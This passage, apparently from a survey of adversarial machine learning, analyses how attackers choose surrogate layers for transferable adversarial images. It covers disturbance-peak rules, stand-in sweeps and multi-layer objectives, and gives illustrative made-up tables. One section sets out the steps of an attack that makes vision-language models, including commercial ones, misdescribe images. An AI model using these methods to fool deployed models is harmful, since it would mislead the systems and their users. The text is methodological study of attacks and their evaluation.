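GoogLeNet seems to have an additional early peak at a pooling step after its second block, where the attack left the targets with 32.4% accuracy. This result may be mislabelled. GoogLeNet pools again shortly before its last two blocks, and the results for the supposedly early step fall almost exactly between those of the blocks on either side of the later pooling step.

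### An illustration: sharing multiplied by influence

Suppose transfer from a layer depends on how much of the layer the target shares, multiplied by how much a change there influences the output. The made-up numbers below illustrate this for a four-stage network in which sharing falls with depth and influence rises.

| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
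| Influence | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Product | 0.09 | 0.28 | **0.40** | 0.30 |

The product of sharing and influence peaks at stage 3, although stage 3 is neither the most shared nor the most influential. Transfer improves from one stage to the next when influence grows by a larger factor than sharing shrinks. Between stages 2 and 3, influence doubles while sharing shrinks by a factor of 1.4, so the product rises. Between stages 3 and 4, influence grows by a factor of only 1.25 while sharing shrinks by a factor of 1.67, so the product falls.

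The same sharing row can give a different peak in an architecture with a different influence row.

| Influence by stage | Product by stage | Peak |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 (high from early on) | 0.27, **0.56**, 0.45, 0.30 | Stage 2 |
| 0.1, 0.4, 0.8, 1.0 (original) | 0.09, 0.28, **0.40**, 0.30 | Stage 3 |
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 1.0 (low until the end) | 0.09, 0.14, 0.20, **0.30** | Stage 4 |

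The model also fits two results from the sweeps on convolutional networks. First, changing the target moved the curve up or down but left the peak in place. In the model, halving every sharing value halves the products and keeps the peak at stage 3. Second, the peak came at earlier layers for targets trained on other data. If sharing falls faster, say 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, multiplying by the original influence values gives 0.09, 0.20, 0.16 and 0.10, and the peak moves to stage 2.

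However, a model with two adjustable rows can reproduce almost any curve. Testing it requires measuring both rows on the same networks without using transfer, which none of these studies did. Sharing also doesn't always follow the pattern in the example. Bansal and colleagues found a stitching penalty close to zero at every depth for twin networks, and with a constant sharing row of 0.9, the curve would peak at the last stage and never fall. For pairs like these, a fall would have to come from overfitting or from the gradient's path through the surrogate.

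A layer's influence may also depend on the type of attack. A targeted attack needs influence over one particular class, which early layers seem to lack, so its transfer should peak at a later layer than an untargeted attack's. The targeted and untargeted sweeps on Inception-v3 differ in this way.

### Predictions for DenseNet and transformers

DenseNet-121's results are hard to explain by the network alone, because its best layer was 31%, 72% and 96% of the way through in the three targeted ImageNet sweeps. The inflection-point hypothesis predicts a single peak, because the features change from task-specific to model-specific at a fixed place. The excess-linearity explanation also relies on a property of the network. It predicts poor transfer from the end of the last dense block, where only one nonlinear activation remains before the pooling and the classifier. But Inkawhich and colleagues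 found their best CIFAR-10 layer there, and in the 2018 tables that layer came within about a point of the best.

Huang and colleagues' first factor, the quality of the attack direction, explains these results better because it depends on the attack as well as the network. The three sweeps used different objectives, which give different directions, and each direction could become reliable at a different depth. The guide experiment shows that changing the direction can reshape a transfer curve, but it doesn't predict the depth at which transfer should peak for each objective.

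For transformers, the clearest curve comes from Wu and colleagues, whose attacks on ViT-B/16 transferred best just before the last block. The inflection-point hypothesis is consistent with such a late peak only if the features stay task-specific until then. This condition conflicts with Raghu and colleagues' finding that the final third of a vision transformer resembles no layer of a ResNet.

The linearity explanation, as Huang and colleagues stated it, doesn't apply to Wu and colleagues' surrogates, DINO and MAE. These models learned without labels, so they have no boundary between classes for the attack to approximate. Overfitting would explain the drop at the last block, but it doesn't predict that the drop should start so late.

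If influence stays low until late in the network, the transfer curve should peak late, as in the last row of the illustration. Naseer and colleagues' results with DeiT suggest this pattern, since the final classifier could make almost no use of the class token from the first six blocks. But a change to the patch tokens in an early block can still reach the class token later. One could measure influence directly by disturbing every block's tokens by the same relative amount, in directions chosen by an attack, and recording how much the output changes.

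## Rules for choosing a layer without access to the target

An attacker who can't test images on the target can't run a layer sweep against it either, so they have to choose the layer by some rule. The loss from using a rule is how much weaker the attack is at the layer the rule picks than at the layer that turns out to work best on the target.

### The disturbance-peak rule

Huang, Gu and colleagues proposed a rule in 2018 that uses only the surrogate, and Huang and colleagues kept it in 2019. Their attack starts from an existing adversarial image x′ and enlarges the disturbance it causes at layer l, which gives a new image x″. The rule compares the two disturbances at every layer k of the surrogate:

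$$r(k) = \frac{\|f_k(x'') - f_k(x)\|_2}{\|f_k(x') - f_k(x)\|_2}$$

An r(k) of 2 means that the new image moves layer k twice as far from its ordinary value as the old one did. The attacker attacks each layer in turn, plots r(k) for each attack, and looks for peaks, which usually appear at the attacked layer. The rule is to use the latest layer whose attack still produces a peak.

The made-up numbers below show how this works in a network with four layers.

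| Attacked layer | r(1) | r(2) | r(3) | r(4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **1.6** | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 1.2 | **1.8** | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 1.5 | **2.0** | 1.4 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The attack on layer 4 hardly enlarges the disturbance, so the rule gives layer 3. Huang and colleagues justify this choice with their three-factor account, under which the preferred layer is the latest one where the first attack has left room to enlarge the disturbance.

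They tested the rule on four CIFAR-10 networks with a perturbation budget of 0.015. The table shows the average accuracy left on the other three networks when x′ came from the ordinary iterative attack. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

| Surrogate | Layer from the rule | Ordinary attack | Rule's layer | Best layer in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | l = 4, end of the third of four stages | 49.6% | 30.3% | 30.3% |
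| SENet-18 | l = 4, end of the third of four stages | 41.1% | 28.5% | 28.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | l = 6, transition after the third dense block | 45.3% | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| GoogLeNet | l = 9, second-to-last block | 53.5% | 31.9% | 30.9% |

The rule's choice was not the best layer only in GoogLeNet, where l = 3 was slightly better than l = 9. Against ResNet-18, for example, l = 3 left 32.7% accuracy and l = 9 left 34.0%. Layer 3 is a pooling step, and its label may be wrong. If it is really the later pooling step, the rule's choice was one step away from the best layer.

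The rule's layer also came within 1.3 points of the best layer when x′ came from the momentum attack, DeepFool or the one-step attack. The gap was larger with Carlini-Wagner, where the rule's layer in GoogLeNet left 58.3% accuracy on DenseNet-121 and the best layer left 51.0%. But every Carlini-Wagner rate in that comparison is a multiple of 1/96, so the test probably used only 96 images, and the gap amounts to seven images. Picking the best of GoogLeNet's 13 layers separately for each target could easily produce a gap of that size by chance.

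The rule's main weakness is that it doesn't define a peak. In 2018, Huang, Gu and colleagues chose l = 7 from the DenseNet-121 curves, which made the results up to 1.4 points worse, while the 2019 version gives l = 6. The attack's objective had changed in between, so the curves may have changed too. When the attack starts from the one-step attack's output, the 2019 choice for ResNet-18 and SENet-18 is l = 6, the class scores. This is the last layer, so a peak there can't mean a rise followed by a fall. The published curves all start from the ordinary iterative attack, so they don't explain this choice.

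Huang, Gu and colleagues tested the pattern on the same four networks where they noticed it, so a fair test would need new networks. Neither paper publishes disturbance curves for ImageNet networks or transformers, so it is unknown whether the rule works for those models.

### Simpler rules on the same networks

The 2018 paper gives results for every layer, so other rules can be evaluated on the same networks. The table shows how many percentage points each of four rules loses, averaged over three targets, again starting from the ordinary iterative attack.

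| Surrogate | Layer that best fools the surrogate | Disturbance peak | End of the second-to-last stage | Best layer against a stand-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 17.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SENet-18 | 9.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0 | 0 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0 to 1 |

Choosing the layer that best fools the surrogate is risky, as it was in the Inception-v3 sweep.

The third rule needs no experiments, only a list of the network's stages (with DenseNet's transition layer counted as part of the stage before it). It did slightly better than the disturbance peak. That isn't strong evidence for the rule, because a simple rule that fits four networks is easy to find after seeing their results. But it shows that the disturbance curves gave an attacker little useful information here beyond what the architecture already provided.

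The last rule, a layer sweep against a stand-in network, identified the best layer in almost every case. The exception is GoogLeNet with DenseNet-121 as the stand-in, where layers 3 and 9 tie, and choosing layer 9 gives results about a point worse on the other two targets.

### Sweeping against a second network

Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy*, applied the stand-in method to ImageNet. They chose layers for ResNet-50 by attacking DenseNet-121, and layers for DenseNet-121 by attacking ResNet-50, using validation images set aside for the search. They then reused those layers against every other target.

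Choosing a layer by testing on a stand-in network relies on the transfer curve keeping its shape when the target changes. The curve's peak moved for targets trained on other data, so the stand-in's training data should resemble the target's. An attacker whose target might be a transformer also has less reason to trust a convolutional stand-in.

### Attacking several layers at once

Another way to reduce the risk of a bad choice is to attack several layers. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues extended the class-probe attack of *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* to a set of layers 𝓛:

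$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \sum_{l \in \mathcal{L}} \lambda_l \left( P_l + \eta\, \frac{\|d_l\|_2}{\|f_l(x)\|_2} \right)$$

Here P_l is the probability that a probe at layer l assigns to the chosen class for the altered image, and d_l is the difference between the layer's outputs for the altered and original images, so the second term rewards any large change at that layer. The weights λ are equal and add up to 1, and η sets the balance between the two terms. A greedy search added layers one at a time, up to five. Another version added the surrogate's own class scores to the objective.

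The table shows how often the attacks produced the chosen label, with a budget of 16/255 and ten steps. The "other targets", which were not used in the search, are VGG-16, MobileNetV2 and a larger network from the surrogate's family.

| Surrogate and target | 1 layer | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers | 1 layer and class scores | 5 layers and class scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
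| ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 (used in the search) | 19.4% | 28.4% | 31.0% | 38.1% | 38.6% | 40.3% | 57.9% |
| ResNet-50 to other targets | 12.6% | 18.5% | 20.3% | 25.4% | 25.3% | 26.8% | 39.3% |
| DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 (used in the search) | 20.4% | 22.3% | 22.2% | 43.7% | 44.4% | 37.4% | 50.1% |
| DenseNet-121 to other targets | 22.2% | 25.9% | 25.2% | 43.7% | 45.0% | 38.3% | 49.8% |

Using five layers instead of one roughly doubled targeted success, both on the targets used in the search and on the others. This supports the stand-in method, but Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues did not search for the best layers for each target, so exactly how much success is lost by using stand-ins is unknown.

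The gains from adding layers were uneven. From ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, the second layer added 9.0 points, the third 2.6, the fourth 7.1 and the fifth 0.5. From DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50, the third layer added nothing and the fourth added 21.5 points. A greedy search normally finds the largest gains first, so the fourth layer may help only in combination with the others, or the search may have ranked the candidates badly on a small set of images.

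Adding the class scores to an attack on a single hidden layer raised targeted success from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 by almost 21 points, slightly more than adding four more hidden layers did. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues included the class scores because an attack on one hidden layer doesn't reliably produce the chosen class even on the surrogate. They help less, and can hurt, when the target has different classes. When the surrogate was trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes and the target on 15 broader ones, adding them to a five-layer attack reduced targeted success from 45.5% to 36.3%.

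Extra layers made much less difference to untargeted success. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, using one layer made DenseNet-121 misclassify 90.3% of images, and using five raised this to 94.2%.

An attacker who has a second network could also use it as a second surrogate. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues compared their attack with attacks on the class scores of up to five networks at once. Adding layers to their attack worked better than adding networks to the ensemble in almost every case. The ensembles improved most when the added network was from the same family as the target.

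In 2018, Wen Zhou and colleagues proposed an untargeted attack that avoids choosing a layer by rewarding large changes at every layer of the surrogate. Huang and colleagues re-implemented it because they could find no published code. On the four CIFAR-10 networks, it reduced the targets' average accuracy to between 35% and 36% across the four surrogates. Huang and colleagues' own attack, using the layer chosen by the disturbance-peak rule, reduced it to between 27% and 32%.

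Attacking every layer was therefore 3 to 9 points weaker than attacking a well-chosen one, but much stronger than attacking a badly chosen one, such as GoogLeNet's last block. Zhou and colleagues' own version might do better than a competitor's re-implementation. The comparison doesn't conflict with the gains from attacking multiple layers in the targeted attacks, where a search picked the layers and the objective was aimed at a specific class.

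### Agreement with the final layer

*Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that chooses layers separately for each image. The attack makes vision-language models describe one image as if it were another. It uses five image encoders as surrogates, including three from CLIP, with a perturbation budget of 16/255 and 300 steps.

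They choose the layers before changing any pixels:

1. Compute the gradient g_final, the direction in pixel space that brings the final class tokens of all the surrogates closer to those of the chosen image.
2. For each hidden layer l of each surrogate, compute the gradient g_l that brings the average of its patch tokens closer to that of the chosen image.
3. Score the layer by the cosine similarity of the two gradients:

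$$s(l) = \frac{g_{final} \cdot g_l}{\|g_{final}\|_2\,\|g_l\|_2}$$

4. Rank all the layers and attack those ranked first, third and fifth, together with the final layer. Skipping ranks is meant to avoid neighbouring layers that hold much the same information.

This rule gives a layer a high score if attacking it would push the pixels in nearly the same direction as attacking the final layer. The disturbance-peak rule is almost the opposite, because it looks for a layer where the ordinary attack has left room for improvement. Neither score measures transfer directly.

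The description of the method leaves some doubt about which procedure the experiments used. Wang, Ma and colleagues repeat the selection at the start of each of three stages, but always with the unaltered image and the same chosen image. The ranking should therefore be the same each time unless random cropping changes it. In their ablation section, they also describe the ranking as based on the similarity of the two images' hidden features, without mentioning gradients.

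In tests on 100 image pairs and five vision-language models, the full attack succeeded 81.4% of the time on average, compared with 62.8% without the layer-selection module. The drop was 33 points on GPT-5.4 but only 4 on LLaVA, and a 4-point difference could be chance with 100 pairs. Without the module, the attack seems to have no hidden layers to work on. If so, the average drop of 18.6 points measures the benefit of attacking hidden layers, not the benefit of choosing them by gradient agreement.

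A second ablation compared different choices of rank and a version with no hidden layers. Ranks 1, 3 and 5 did best, ahead of the top three ranks. No comparison used the same three layers for every image, such as those that worked for CLIP encoders in *SGHA-Attack*, so there is no evidence that choosing layers by gradient agreement is better than a fixed choice.

### Tuning the layer on the reported targets

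Many published layer choices were made in hindsight. Researchers test an attack at a range of layers against several networks, choose the layer that works best, and then report its success on those same networks, which they describe as unseen. An attacker without access to the target couldn't choose a layer this way.

*SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), a 2023 survey by Suya, Suri and colleagues, classifies 164 attacks on image classifiers by what the attacker knows. It separates attackers who can send images to the target and see its answers from those who can't. An attack that chooses its layer by testing on the target belongs to the first group. For example, testing GoogLeNet's 13 layers with the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images requires 130,000 answers from each target.

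Suya and colleagues argue that researchers should compare attacks only when the attackers have the same knowledge. In one example, a published attack with four surrogates needed 1,242 queries on average, compared with 2,317 for a competing attack with no surrogates. With the same four surrogates, the competing attack needed 117. Feature-level attacks can gain a similar unfair advantage because they have a layer to tune, unlike ordinary attacks on the class scores.

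They also discuss a closely related problem, when to stop an attack. An attacker can't know the best number of steps in advance, and success on the surrogate is a poor guide. In their tests, attacks fooled the surrogates on nearly all images almost immediately, while success on the target kept rising. Against an adversarially trained target, success peaked after about ten steps even though the loss on the surrogates kept growing. Choosing the layer that best fools the surrogate can mislead an attacker in the same way, as it did in ResNet-18.

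Tuning on the target inflates the results by an amount that depends on the shape of the curve and the size of the test. For Huang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks, the best layer in hindsight was at most 1.3 points better than the layer the rule chose when the test was large. The inflation should be greater in sweeps with few images or very low success rates, such as Gao and colleagues' targeted attacks from VGG-19.

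Choosing the layer by testing on the targets also affects one of Huang and colleagues' main ImageNet comparisons. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, their attack left Inception-v4 with 16.3% accuracy, compared with 21.5% for the all-layer attack. They label this result "optimal", a term they use elsewhere in the paper for a layer chosen that way. Their attack might still be better, since tuning made little difference on CIFAR-10, but the 5.2-point lead is probably an overestimate. The layer they attacked, Conv2d_4a_3x3, is also weak evidence of which layer a surrogate-only rule would choose in Inception-v3.

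A shared protocol, such as that of the 2026 benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues, gives every attack the same budget, images and targets, but the attacks may still use layers that their inventors tuned on networks similar to those targets. Choosing the layer on one group of networks and reporting results on another avoids this problem. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues did so for six of their eight pairs of networks. For the other two pairs, the layer search had already used the target, so keeping separate images for the search was not enough.

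Wang, Ma and colleagues compared settings such as the ranks on four open models that they also report as targets. Their attack beat the strongest earlier one by an average of 6.8 points on those four models and by 8.7 points on the other eight, six of which are commercial. The lead therefore doesn't seem to come from tuning on the targets, but the comparison tests the whole attack, not the layer rule alone.
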